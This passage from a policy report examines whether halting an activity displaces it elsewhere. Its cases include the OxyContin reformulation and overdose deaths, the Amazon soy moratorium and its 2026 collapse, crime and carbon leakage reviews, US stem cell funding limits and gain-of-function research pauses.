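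This is good evidence that OxyContin was not the only factor, but it does not overturn the national studies. West Virginia had the highest rate of opioid prescribing in the country, and prescriptions there later fell unusually fast. It is also unclear what users would have been reacting to at the 2011 turning point, since hydrocodone shipments peaked in early 2009 and oxycodone shipments in early 2014, and neither date fitted the deaths better than 2011. Lundstrom and colleagues still explain the deaths by displacement, because they think a shrinking supply of legal pills drove people to illegal drugs. They disagree with the other studies about which cut in supply mattered most.

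### Existing users and future users

Most of the benefit of a pill that is hard to misuse might take years to appear. People who were already dependent in 2010 could switch to heroin, but others might never become dependent. Deaths could then rise for some years among existing users and fall later, as fewer new users replaced them. Alpert and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest that such pills may work better in countries whose opioid problems are just beginning.

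Deaths among people addicted to heroin occur on average five to ten years after they start using, so Evans and colleagues think the new pill's full effect may take a decade or more to appear. They also expect the effect to be small, and roughly calculate that the pill might eventually prevent 120 overdose deaths a year.

*The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (Powell and Pacula, 2021) extends the comparison between states to 2017 to look for this improvement, but finds the opposite. The link between earlier OxyContin misuse and heroin deaths kept growing until 2016 and weakened only in 2017. From 2013, deaths from fentanyl and other synthetic opioids also rose faster in the states where OxyContin misuse had been highest. By 2017, a typical difference between states in earlier misuse was associated with 4.5 more synthetic opioid deaths and 4.7 more overdose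 deaths of all kinds per 100,000 people.

Cocaine deaths rose by 1.3 per 100,000 in the same states. Almost all of the increase was in deaths that also involved synthetic opioids, so either dealers were mixing fentanyl into cocaine or users were taking both.

Powell and Pacula argue that the withdrawal enlarged the illegal market, and that suppliers then met the extra demand cheaply with fentanyl. If so, the replacement became more harmful relative to OxyContin after 2010, as illegal suppliers changed what they sold, and people who had never misused OxyContin were also exposed to that harm. *The opioid mortality epidemic in North America* also argues that fentanyl probably arrived in response to the shrinking supply of pills.

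First-time treatment admissions give no evidence that withdrawing the original pill reduced the number of people becoming dependent, as had been hoped. First-time admissions for heroin rose more in states where misuse had previously been more common, and first-time admissions for opioids as a whole did not fall in those states relative to others. Admissions are an imperfect measure, because people can be dependent for years before they seek treatment and states report admissions inconsistently.

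These later results need more caution than the estimates for 2011 to 2013. The comparison assumes that without the withdrawal, overdose deaths would have followed the same path in high-misuse and low-misuse states for seven years. If fentanyl reached the high-misuse states first for some other reason, such as existing smuggling routes, Powell and Pacula would be blaming the withdrawal for deaths it did not cause. They controlled for general painkiller misuse, which should remove some of this bias but perhaps not all.

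If they are even partly right, the benefit to future users is unlikely to make up for the losses soon. In a country of about 325 million people, one extra death per 100,000 people each year is about 3,250 deaths a year. If 120 deaths were prevented each year, it would take 27 years to offset one year of those extra deaths.

### Conditions that made the switch likely

Dependent users wanted opioids as much after August 2010 as before. Many also had access to a supplier, and the weaker results in states with little heroin suggest that this mattered. Alpert and colleagues suggest that restricting a drug and its substitutes together would give users less room to switch. That is plausible if the restrictions reach the illegal substitutes. Restricting more kinds of legal pill may not be enough, because in West Virginia the shift to illegal opioids followed a decline in prescription opioids generally.

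Purdue's change also came without extra treatment for the people it affected. Alpert and colleagues argue that treating addiction, including with medication, would reduce the demand that sends people to dealers. Someone who is no longer dependent has much less reason to replace the missing pill with heroin. None of these studies compares withdrawing a pill with and without added treatment, so they do not show how many deaths treatment would have prevented.

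## The Amazon soy moratorium, and how often displacement is found

The Amazon soy moratorium was an agreement among grain traders not to buy soybeans grown on newly cleared land in the Brazilian Amazon. It began in 2006 and held until most of the traders left in early 2026. The main statistical study found that the agreement greatly reduced clearing, with no clear sign that the clearing moved nearby. Results from an economic model suggest that a little over half of it moved elsewhere. Even by that estimate, the agreement reduced forest loss worldwide.

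People remember the halts involving Germany's reactors, Hawaii's swordfish and OxyContin because they may have backfired. Judging how likely the next halt is to backfire also requires cases that went better, and reviews that count outcomes across many cases.

### Who had to comply

In May 2006 Greenpeace published a report linking three American traders, Cargill, Bunge and ADM, to the clearing of millions of hectares of the Amazon. By July two Brazilian trade associations had announced a two-year ban on buying soy from newly cleared land in the Amazon biome, the region ecologists class as rainforest. The associations accounted for 90 percent of the trade in Amazon soy, according to *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation* (Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues, 2020). The traders kept renewing the ban and in 2016 extended it indefinitely. The ban at first covered land cleared after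 July 2006, but the traders later moved the date to July 2008.

Farmers did not have to sign anything. They could still clear forest where the law allowed and plant soy there, but they had to sell the crop to the traders who handled the other 10 percent. Those traders would have needed far more storage, transport and money to take it all. The companies in the agreement also refused to finance such soy, which mattered to farmers who borrowed to plant.

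A working group of traders, environmental organisations and government agencies checked compliance. Each year it mapped the soy fields in every municipality with more than about 5,000 hectares of the crop and compared new fields with the government's satellite record of deforestation. It then used field visits and a public register of farm boundaries to identify the farms that had broken the rules, and traders had to check suppliers against the resulting list. Rausch reports in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium* that the monitored municipalities contained 98 percent of the soy area in the 2018/19 season, though the group assessed only clearings larger than 25 hectares.

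The rule applied to whole farms, so a farmer could not sell soy from old fields to a big trader and soy from newly cleared land to someone else.

### Measuring the forest saved

Before the moratorium, 30 percent of new soy fields in the Amazon replaced forest, and afterwards only about 1 percent did, according to Mongabay's *Brazil's soy moratorium dramatically reduced Amazon deforestation* (2015). How much of that drop was due to the moratorium is unclear, because the government was cracking down on deforestation at the same time. Clearing across the Brazilian Amazon fell by 84 percent between 2004 and 2012, and it started falling before the moratorium.

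Heilmayr and colleagues separated the two causes by comparing places the moratorium should have affected with places it should not have. They laid a 2 km grid over the part of Brazil where most of the clearing happens and used satellite maps to find when each forested point lost its trees. The moratorium covered only soy grown in the Amazon biome. Farmers also grow soy in the neighbouring Cerrado, a wooded savanna, and both regions contain land unsuitable for soy. If the moratorium worked, clearing should have declined most on Amazon land suitable for soy.

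After 2006, annual clearing on the Amazon's soy-suitable land fell by 0.98 percentage points more than on its unsuitable land. Lower soy prices or stricter policing of soy farmers might explain part of this. The corresponding difference in the Cerrado, where the moratorium did not apply, was 0.42 points, which leaves 0.56 points. The full model, which makes all the comparisons at once, gives 0.66 points a year, with a 95 percent interval of 0.34 to 0.98.

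By this estimate, clearing on soy-suitable Amazon land was 35 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, which saved about 18,000 square kilometres of forest from 2006 to 2016 (plus or minus 9,000). The moratorium accounts for about a quarter of the fall in clearing on such land since the early 2000s, and government policy and other causes account for the rest.

In the states of Mato Grosso and Pará, the moratorium cut clearing by about 1.5 percentage points a year on registered farms that the working group monitored. There was no clear change on farms that were neither registered nor monitored. Registration also had no detectable effect outside the area the moratorium covered. This pattern makes it more believable that the moratorium caused the reduction, because a general loss of interest in clearing land would probably not have been limited to monitored areas.

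One dissenting study, Pede's dissertation *Expansão da soja na Amazônia brasileira*, compares land on either side of the biome's border and finds no statistically significant effect on clearing for soy. A comparison at the border provides little evidence about forest deep inside the Amazon. It would also miss an effect if farmers just outside the border behaved as though the moratorium covered them. Still, the 35 percent figure depends on which land researchers compare.

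### Where the soy went

Brazil did not grow less soy under the moratorium. Rausch, Reis and colleagues (2026) report in *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* that the Amazon's soy area more than tripled during that time. Farmers planted mostly on old cattle pasture, which was plentiful. Between 9.7 and 15 million hectares suitable for soy had lost their forest before the 2008 cut-off.

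Nearly all the soy was still grown elsewhere, but a hectare of soy on old pasture does far less damage than a hectare on newly cleared land. Under the net-harm test, this low relative harm meant that a displacement rate near 1 did not matter much. By contrast, dependent OxyContin users had no comparably safe replacement on sale, and the replacements available to Germany's grid were mostly coal and gas plants.

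Growing soy on old pasture spared forest only if the ranchers who gave up the pasture did not clear forest elsewhere. Trase's *Indirect land-use change deforestation linked to soy threatens prospects for sustainable intensification* (2020) argues that soy still causes deforestation in this way. To test the idea, Heilmayr and colleagues repeated their analysis using only land that had not become soy by 2017. They found no significant rise in clearing for other purposes in the Amazon or the nearby Cerrado. One possible reason is that people often clear forest to sell the land later. Under the moratorium, pasture cleared after 2008 could never be used to grow soy for the big traders, so it was worth less.

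The other worry is that soy farmers moved to the Cerrado and cleared savanna instead. Mongabay's *Saving the Amazon has come at the cost of Cerrado deforestation* (2018) describes research comparing Pará, in the Amazon, with Tocantins, in the Cerrado. Between 2003 and 2015, the deforestation rate fell from 7.8 to 2.5 percent in Pará and rose from 0.36 to 0.8 percent in Tocantins. The researchers attributed part of both changes to farms and ranches moving. These figures alone are weak evidence, because they start three years before the moratorium and Tocantins might have lost more savanna anyway as demand for soy grew.

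Heilmayr and colleagues looked for the same movement by comparing soy-suitable Cerrado land near the Amazon border with similar land further away. They report no significant increase in clearing near the border, but their best estimate was an increase of 0.28 points a year, with a 95 percent interval from roughly −0.12 to 0.68. The top of that range is as large as the fall in the Amazon, though it would apply to a smaller area. A second test is more reassuring. If many soy farmers had moved into the Cerrado, clearing there should have risen on soy-suitable land relative to unsuitable land, and it did not.

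Moffette and Gibbs, in *Agricultural Displacement and Deforestation Leakage in the Brazilian Legal Amazon*, find that the moratorium pushed soy into the less regulated region, but onto land that was already clear, mainly pasture. When meat-packers made similar agreements about cattle three years later, the displaced activity increased deforestation. The two agreements covered neighbouring farms in the same country, so the difference probably comes from the product. Cattle can be moved between ranches, so a ranch that has cleared forest can sell calves to one that hasn't, which then sells them to the meat-packer. According to *Addressing indirect sourcing in zero deforestation commodity supply chains*, this laundering is widespread, and the meat-packers' commitments have hardly changed overall deforestation.

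Soy fields are easier to police because they don't move, but soy has a similar gap, since some traders buy through intermediaries. In 2018, soy grew on about 880 square kilometres of land cleared after the cut-off date, which was 4.8 percent of the deforestation in the monitored area.

### A model that finds more displacement

The highest estimate comes from an economic model. In *Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation* (2022), Villoria, Garrett and colleagues simulated world farming from 2011 to 2016 with and without the moratorium. They assumed the moratorium stopped clearing only in municipalities where the committed companies bought at least 75 percent of the exported soy. Farmers there could not expand into forest, so farmland became scarcer and more valuable, which gave people elsewhere a reason to clear more.

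In the simulation, the moratorium prevented 409,000 hectares of clearing. It also caused about 215,000 hectares of extra clearing elsewhere in Brazil, equal to 53 percent of the amount prevented, and another 13,000 hectares abroad. Much of the extra clearing in Brazil was in parts of the Amazon where the restriction had no effect. Together, the clearing in Brazil and abroad gives a displacement rate of 0.56 and a net reduction of 180,000 hectares. Little clearing moved abroad because China buys soy mainly from Brazil and the United States, and American farmers could plant more of it on existing farmland.

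Displacement within Brazil was high because the restricted municipalities held only 10 percent of the country's forest. This fits the rule that a halt loses a larger share of its benefit when it covers a small part of an activity. In other scenarios, where more companies took part, displacement within Brazil fell to between 43 and 50 percent.

If the model were right, clearing should have increased in parts of the Amazon where the moratorium had little force. Heilmayr and colleagues found no relative increase in places that the working group did not monitor, which counts against the model's 53 percent figure. But they concede that their method cannot rule out distant or indirect displacement, which a model that follows land and crop prices is built to include. The true displacement rate could be anywhere from close to zero to about half. Even at the top of that range, the moratorium reduced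 total clearing. It also did more good than harm unless the land cleared elsewhere was at least twice as valuable per hectare, which seems unlikely because much of it was Amazon forest too.

### How the agreement came apart

The traders acted together, which left farmers with few other buyers and let opponents attack the moratorium as a cartel. Farm groups complained to CADE, Brazil's competition authority, that the buyers were running a collective boycott with stricter conditions than the law required. According to *Soy Moratorium* (2026), an account by the Brazilian law firm Lefosse, CADE's investigators opened proceedings in August 2025 against two trade associations and about 30 companies and ordered them to suspend the moratorium or pay 250,000 reais a day. A federal court blocked that order within days, and in November a Supreme Court justice froze all the cases.

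The traders left because a law in Mato Grosso, the state that grows the most soy, ended tax benefits for companies in the pact from 1 January 2026. Associated Press' *Brazil soy industry's exit from moratorium on using Amazon land* (2026) reports that the head of the state's soy growers' association put the value of the benefits at about 4 billion reais ($744 million) a year. The main traders' association announced its withdrawal within days. Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026) reports that by July the moratorium's website no longer listed any member companies.

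On 12 August the Supreme Court ruled that the moratorium was constitutional but that states could deny tax breaks to companies that took part (Associated Press' *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy* (2026)). CADE then dropped its case and rejected a final appeal on 7 October. Traders are therefore free to revive the moratorium, but that would cost them a lot of money in the most important states.

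Rausch and colleagues forecast that the end of the moratorium will cause 1.4 million hectares of extra clearing over ten years, give or take 0.67 million. The forecast projects the earlier estimate forward, so it has the same uncertainties, and it ignores recent changes such as the growth of biofuel production in the Amazon. It also doesn't subtract any clearing that might now move back from elsewhere. If the model's displacement rate of 0.56 is right, the net loss worldwide would be nearer 0.6 million hectares. The Swiss branch of the conservation group WWF funded the work, and WWF's Brazilian branch defended the moratorium in court.

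Most of the companies that left still promise individually to reduce deforestation. Rausch and colleagues doubt that these promises can replace the moratorium, because farmers who have not recently cleared land can sell to the strict companies while those who have sell to the others. The Cerrado already has this problem, as individual promises there cover less than half of soy exports. Cammelli, Carlson and Garrett calculate that these promises leave more than half of the Cerrado's soy-suitable forest unprotected.

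### What reviews of many cases find

Criminologists have tested for displacement hundreds of times. If a town puts better locks or lighting in one neighbourhood, burglars may go to the next. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of such measures, which contained 574 tests for side effects. Signs of displacement appeared in 26 percent of the tests. In 27 percent, crime also fell in places or against targets that the measure did not cover, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. Where crime moved, the increase was on average smaller than the reduction the measure had achieved.

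Diffusion may occur because offenders do not know exactly where the new measures end, or because finding another suitable target takes more effort than the crime is worth. When Bennett and Wright (1984) interviewed burglars, only 43 percent said they would look for another target if something stopped them.

Newer reviews have similar findings. In *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) found from 16 evaluations with usable data that extra policing in one area was more likely to reduce crime nearby than to increase it. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* covers 43 studies of larger areas, combines 20 of them statistically, and also finds that displacement is uncommon.

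These results do not carry over directly to traded goods. When a country withholds oil, the price rises and draws in other producers, but no similar price rise draws in new burglars when a householder fits a better lock. Drug dealing is the closest thing to a market in the criminological literature, and there reviewers themselves expect other dealers to replace one who is arrested.

The best-known average for halts that work through prices comes from Branger and Quirion (2014), who pooled 310 estimates of carbon leakage from 25 studies. On average, leakage cancelled 14 percent of the emission cuts, and most estimates were between 5 and 25 percent. When countries also taxed the carbon in imports, the average fell to 6 percent. These estimates come from models, so their spread reflects economists' disagreement about how markets work as much as real differences between policies.

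Estimates for forests are higher and vary much more. Murray and colleagues' results range from under 10 percent to over 90 percent across different American regions and kinds of forest project. The 84 percent figure for timber from federal forests in the Pacific Northwest, from Wear and Murray (2004), is near the top of that range.

| Kind of restriction | Evidence | What it found |
|---|---|---|
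| Locks, lighting and similar crime prevention (Guerette and Bowers) | 574 tests in 102 evaluations | Displacement in 26% of tests, spreading benefits in 27% |
| Crime control over larger areas (*Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*) | 43 studies | Displacement uncommon |
| Carbon limits in some countries (Branger and Quirion) | 310 model estimates in 25 studies | Average 14% of the cut, mostly 5–25% |
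| Forest carbon projects in the United States (Murray and colleagues) | One model, several regions and project types | From under 10% to over 90% |
| Federal timber in the Pacific Northwest (Wear and Murray) | One case | 84% of the timber |

The crime figures in this table measure how often researchers saw any displacement, while the carbon and forest figures measure how much of the activity moved. Researchers could see some displacement 26 percent of the time even if, on average, only 5 percent of the activity moved.

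### Famous cases and invisible ones

In that review, about 150 of the 574 tests found that crime moved, and about as many found that the surrounding area improved. Citing only the first group would make it seem that crime always moves. Economists and reporters choose cases in a similar way, though usually without meaning to mislead. A halt that backfires makes a better story than one that worked as planned, and researchers have more reason to investigate a halt when they suspect it went wrong.

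Chance makes this worse, because most estimates of displacement are imprecise. Some come out much too high, and people quote those. The best-known figure for the Kyoto Protocol, Babiker's 130 percent, was the highest his model produced.

The opposite error is to miss displacement, which is very hard to see when it spreads thinly over a large area. In the soy model, the extra clearing elsewhere in Brazil cancelled half of the moratorium's benefit, but it came to only about 4 percent of all the forest the country lost in those years. Deforestation rates can double or halve within a decade for other reasons, so nobody looking at national figures would notice an extra 4 percent.

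The amount of displacement researchers find depends heavily on how wide an area they study. Wear and Murray found that other producers in the western United States replaced 43 percent of the lost timber. The figure rose to 58 percent when they included the rest of the country, and to 84 percent when they added Canada. The crime reviews may also have missed some displacement, because most of the studies checked only nearby streets, and only for a short time.

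Famous cases therefore tend to overstate displacement, while studies that find none may have searched too small an area. These errors do not cancel out. Relying on famous cases is the bigger risk for local activities like burglary, where displacement is usually visible if it happens. For oil, timber or soy, which sell in world markets, the bigger risk is missing part of the displacement.

A study can also find no displacement because the halt did nothing. *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia's palm oil sector* (2026) finds that companies mostly kept their promises to avoid oil from newly cleared land, but that the promises had no measurable effect on deforestation. If the promises prevented little clearing, there was little clearing to move elsewhere.

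### Using an average to judge a new case

A forecaster can predict the effect of a new halt by starting from the average effect of similar halts and adjusting it more when the evidence about the new case is better. A standard method is to take a weighted average of that starting figure and the estimate for the new case. The estimate's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error, and the starting figure's weight is 1 divided by the square of the typical spread between cases.

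The swordfish closure in Hawaii can serve as an example. Chan and Pan estimated a displacement rate of 1.01, with a standard error of about 0.38. Suppose, purely for illustration, that comparable halts average 0.5 and typically differ from that by 0.25. The average then gets a weight of 16 and the swordfish estimate a weight of about 7, so the combined figure is

(16 × 0.5 + 7 × 1.01) ÷ 23 ≈ 0.65

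If the swordfish estimate had been much more precise, with a standard error of 0.1, its weight would have been 100 and the result about 0.94. Good evidence about a case should override the average, but a noisy estimate should move the result only part of the way from the average.

When nobody has measured displacement, as with any halt that has not happened yet, the forecaster has to take the average from past halts and adjust it for what makes the case unusual. The soy moratorium had three advantages. It bound 90 percent of the trade, so rivals had little room to expand. Farmers had old pasture they could use instead of forest, and satellites could check whether they did. A similar agreement in the Cerrado would lack the wide coverage, and one for cattle is much harder to check by satellite, so for both the forecaster should start from a higher displacement rate than the one for Amazon soy.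 But if the average already comes from halts that bound nearly everyone, lowering it for wide coverage would count the same fact twice.

The choice of comparable halts usually affects a displacement forecast more than the arithmetic does. A forecaster who compares a new logging halt to crime prevention will expect almost no displacement, while one who compares it to Pacific Northwest timber will expect most of the logging to move. When both comparisons seem reasonable, giving a range that includes both estimates is more honest than averaging them.

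These averages don't measure how harmful the replacement activity is. In the swordfish case, lowering the displacement rate from 1.01 to 0.65 does not settle how much harm the replacement fishing did, because the studies disagree far more about how many turtles the foreign boats caught. A forecaster would learn more from putting observers on those boats than from another review of displacement.

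## Research pauses in stem cells and dangerous pathogens

In August 2001 the US government refused to pay for research on newly created human embryonic stem cells. American research in the field fell well behind for about three years and then largely recovered, helped by private donors, state governments and foreign collaborators. The government also stopped paying for some experiments on dangerous viruses in 2014 and for a wider range of pathogen research in 2025. There is very little evidence on whether that work moved elsewhere.

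Displacement works differently in research because no price rises when a laboratory stops. Scientists compete to be first, so a halt in one country leaves discoveries for others to make. But they also build on one another's results, so a halt can slow scientists in other countries too.

### What the 2001 policy stopped

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, which makes them useful for studying disease and perhaps for repairing damaged tissue. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. The method destroyed the embryo, and Congress had banned federal funding for research that destroyed embryos, so Thomson used money from the company Geron. The cells keep dividing in the laboratory, and the cells descended from one embryo are called a line.

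In August 2000 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, offered to pay for work on stem cell lines that others had created with private money. The new Bush administration cancelled the meeting that was to review the first applications. On 9 August 2001 the president limited federal funding to research on lines that already existed. He said more than 60 would qualify, but five years later scientists could use only 21. Those had been grown on mouse cells, which made them less suitable for medical treatments.

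Scientists could still create and study new stem cell lines with private, state or local money, but they had to keep this work separate from anything the federal government paid for. That often meant a second laboratory with its own staff and equipment. Fred Gage, who studied brain cells at the Salk Institute in California, said in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* that he was limiting his effort in the field. So some of the halted research was probably not done, at least for a while.

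### Measuring the American shortfall

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much research the United States lost. They started with 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells, taken from a review that NIH published shortly before the new policy. Almost any later study in the field would have to cite at least one of them, so the researchers counted the citing papers each year up to 2007 and separated those led from the United States from those led elsewhere.

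The American share of world science was shrinking anyway, so the study needed a comparison group, and it used 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. Like human embryonic stem cells, RNA interference was an American breakthrough of 1998, and biologists were about as excited by it, but it faced no new funding rules. The policy could have affected research on adult and animal stem cells, which might otherwise seem a closer match, because scientists who could not get money for human embryonic cells might have turned to those instead.

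American follow-on work was 51 percent lower than expected in 2001 and 59 percent lower in 2002–03, relative to foreign research and after allowing for the trend in RNA interference. The gap shrank to 29 percent in 2004–07, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically detectable.

The August announcement cannot have caused most of the decline in 2001, because a paper usually appears six months to a year after the project starts. Furman and colleagues attribute the decline to uncertainty about funding after the 2000 election. That is plausible, but if they are right, the estimates measure the effect of a hostile political climate as well as the policy.

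These percentages also compare the United States with other countries, so the gap would have widened if foreign laboratories had taken over American projects. There is little sign that they did, since foreign research that built on the stem cell papers did not clearly grow faster than foreign research on RNA interference. The study had only 16 original papers and could have missed a moderate increase, but much of the missing American work in those first years was probably delayed or abandoned.

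By contrast, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) conclude in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* that the policy had no significant overall effect on the amount of American research. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published up to 2010 and found that the United States had produced 34 percent of them, the same as its share of papers on RNA interference and slightly more than its share of other stem cell research.

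The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Scientists published only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells in the first five years after Thomson's discovery, so a total through 2010 mostly reflects the years after the American recovery. Vakili and colleagues also find an early lag. Together, the studies suggest that the policy held American research back for a few years but did not permanently reduce the country's role.

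### Donors, states and foreign partners

The top 25 American universities recovered fastest. Their output over the whole period was about 33 percent below the expected level, compared with 46 percent at other institutions, and they had almost completely caught up by the end. Harvard opened a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Scientists at less famous universities depended more on federal grants and found them harder to replace.

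Working with foreign scientists also helped. The number of papers written only by Americans fell the most, while Furman and colleagues found no effect after 2001 on papers that had both American and foreign authors. A partner in a country with looser rules could do the restricted part of a project while the American scientist stayed in the United States.

American scientists' choice of foreign partners supports this explanation. Nearly 30 percent of American papers on human embryonic stem cells had a foreign co-author. From 2002 to 2010, American scientists in the field worked with colleagues in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with colleagues in restrictive ones. In other stem cell research and in RNA interference, the ratio was only 1.5.

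State governments provided much larger sums, but later. In November 2004 California's voters approved Proposition 71, which promised $3 billion for stem cell research over ten years. Vestal, a reporter for the news service Stateline, put the commitments of seven states at nearly $5 billion over ten years. New Jersey was the first state to pay out any money, in December 2005, and lawsuits delayed California's first grants until April 2006. State money therefore cannot have started the recovery, which was under way in 2004.

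State funding did affect where the research took place. Until about 2007, output in states that began funding in 2005 or 2006 followed much the same trend as in states that never did. It then rose sharply in the funded states and declined in the others. California eventually produced 30 percent of American papers in the field and Massachusetts 12 percent. Both were already strong in biology, so some of this growth might have happened without the programmes, but the timing suggests that the funding contributed.

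*Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, in The Scientist, argued at the time that the federal policy had increased total funding by provoking states, companies and donors into paying. If so, the displacement rate, measured in money, was above 1. That is possible, since Vakili and colleagues cite $250 million from the states in 2007, while NIH spent $88 million on human embryonic stem cells in 2008. But Furman and colleagues note that little of the approved state money had reached researchers by 2007, and nobody knows how much NIH would have spent if Bush had left the earlier rules in place.

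### Whether the scientists moved

The most famous departure was Roger Pedersen's move from the University of California at San Francisco to Britain in 2001. Reporters linked it to Bush's announcement. Pedersen did blame political uncertainty, but he had decided to leave before the policy existed.

Levine (2006), in *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*, surveyed 365 American stem cell researchers in late 2005 and 1,029 biomedical researchers in less controversial fields a few months later. Among scientists who ran their own laboratories, 34 percent of the stem cell group thought they were likely to leave their institution within three or four years, compared with 21 percent of the others. Stem cell scientists in states that restricted the research were especially likely to expect a move.

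Levine asked about intentions to move, and only about a third of the scientists he contacted replied. Those who wanted to leave may have been more likely to answer. Politics was only one of their reasons. When Levine asked laboratory heads which factor would matter most in a decision to move, 37 percent chose the network of colleagues at the new place, and only 15 percent chose state funding for stem cell research.

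Job offers suggest that many of the scientists who did move would stay in the country. According to Capitol Weekly's *study sees stem cell gold rush*, a third of the offers that stem cell scientists received from within the United States came from California. A 2008 list from the California State Controller's Office includes scientists who had come from Harvard, Princeton and Johns Hopkins, and one from Scotland. The list is weak evidence by itself, because California's universities recruit from those places every year.

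Addresses on published papers give a better picture of actual moves. Researchers working on human embryonic stem cells moved abroad somewhat more often in 2003, but the increase was not statistically clear and soon disappeared. Among those who changed cities, the share going to California rose from about 5 percent in 2003 to 12 percent in 2006, then fell to about 7 percent. Most of these researchers already worked in states that supported the research, so they had no need to move.

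Moving abroad is also harder than moving between states. *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* finds that scientists preferred countries with permissive rules, but that China appealed mainly to American researchers of Chinese origin. Language, family and colleagues can keep people at home even when another country offers more freedom, which limits how far a halt disperses them. The same ties affect scientists from weapons programmes that have shut down, whose knowledge is far more dangerous.

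### Funding limits and legal bans

Some countries went further than the United States and made parts of the research illegal. Germany, for example, allowed work on existing lines but banned the creation of new ones. Vakili and colleagues divided countries into permissive and restrictive groups and compared their shares of the world's papers:

| | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
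|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal funding limit) | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| 34 permissive countries | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| 10 restrictive countries | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The restrictive countries produced only 11 percent of the papers on human embryonic stem cells, but more than a quarter of those on other stem cells. Japan produced 4 percent of the embryonic papers and 9 percent of the others, while Israel produced 4 percent and 1 percent. Under a funding limit, unlike a ban on the work itself, a scientist can still look for another funder.

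Part of the gap might have existed even without the laws. Countries where many people object to embryo research are more likely to restrict it, and their scientists may be less interested in doing it. The table also compares shares, so it cannot show whether the bans reduced the world total or only moved research to places like Israel and Singapore.

Whether displacement defeated the American policy depends on its aim. Bush said federal money should support research only where "the life or death decision has already been made". If the aim was to keep taxpayers from supporting the destruction of more embryos, the policy worked even if private laboratories took over all the research. But displacement matters a great deal if the aim was to save embryos, because it then makes no difference whether an embryo is destroyed in Wisconsin or Israel.

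In 2014, Moon and Cho examined the creation of new stem cell lines, the relevant work here, separately from other stem cell research. According to Vakili and colleagues, they found that the American share of papers on creating lines fell by about 6 percent relative to the American share of the whole field. Permissive countries meanwhile concentrated on this work, especially between 2002 and 2005. Some of the activity Bush objected to therefore seems to have moved abroad. But paper counts don't measure how many embryos laboratories used, so nobody can calculate the net effect.

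In 2006 Takahashi and Yamanaka in Japan reprogrammed ordinary mouse cells to behave much like embryonic stem cells, and researchers did the same with human cells a year later. This substitute doesn't require destroying embryos, so for those who object to that, its relative harm is close to zero. Researchers had a reason to look for such a method because of the restrictions, but they also had strong medical reasons, since cells made from a patient's own tissue are less likely to be rejected.

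### The pause on dangerous virus research

In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals, for example by helping them spread through the air. SARS and MERS are coronaviruses that cause severe lung disease in people. Scientists had argued about such "gain-of-function" research since 2011, when two teams made a bird flu virus that could pass between ferrets. Supporters thought the research could help predict and prevent pandemics, while critics feared that an accident could start one. Several safety failures at federal laboratories in 2014 made the dispute more urgent.

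The government also asked scientists to pause work already under way, whoever funded it. The pause initially affected about 20 NIH projects, but NIH later exempted roughly half, including several that supported the development of MERS treatments or vaccines. Only about ten projects therefore stayed stopped.

NIH lifted the pause in December 2017. Under the new rules, a health department panel had to review any project likely to create a more dangerous potential pandemic virus before the department funded it. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects in its first few years. In 2024 the government wrote broader rules, which took effect on 6 May 2025.

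The day before, President Trump had ordered officials to revise or replace those rules and told agencies to suspend federal funding for research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work. Officials had 120 days to write a replacement policy, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). They missed that deadline, Reason (2025) reported in September. The policy was released on 28 July 2026, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

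*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) permanently bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The ban covers work on any biological agent, including those that affect only animals or crops, if the work could seriously harm society. The 2014 pause applied to only three kinds of virus. If a project might fall within the definition, an agency cannot fund it until an independent panel confirms that it does not. The 2025 suspension continues until agencies have issued their own instructions and set up the reviews, which they are supposed to do by January 2027.

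Several provisions are meant to prevent displacement. The government will not fund life sciences research in countries it considers a security concern, and other foreign laboratories must meet American safety standards to receive its money. Universities that take federal life sciences funding must report every year any privately funded work of this kind, and they can lose that funding for up to five years if they break the rules. These provisions go much further than the stem cell policy, which allowed a university to do the restricted research in a separate building.

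Private laboratories that take no federal money remain largely free to continue. The policy only encourages them to adopt similar controls and warns that they could later lose access to federal money. According to a footnote, stopping all such research by American organizations would require new legislation. The policy also allows most research done only on computers, although the government plans to monitor how AI is used in biology.

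### Whether the virus research moved

Nobody seems to have studied the pathogen pause the way Furman and colleagues studied the stem cell restrictions. Such a study would be difficult because about ten stopped projects are too few for a statistical comparison, and a laboratory that took over one of the stopped experiments might avoid publicity.

The best-known claim is that the 2014 pause pushed coronavirus research to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, but the timing does not fit well. The NIH grant that supported the institute's work on bat coronaviruses, through the New York organization EcoHealth Alliance, began in June 2014, four months before the pause. In 2016 NIH asked whether some of the planned experiments fell under the pause, and decided that they did not. This suggests that the pause had gaps in its coverage, which is a different problem from displacement. Other work may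 still have moved, and this evidence does not settle how the COVID-19 pandemic began.

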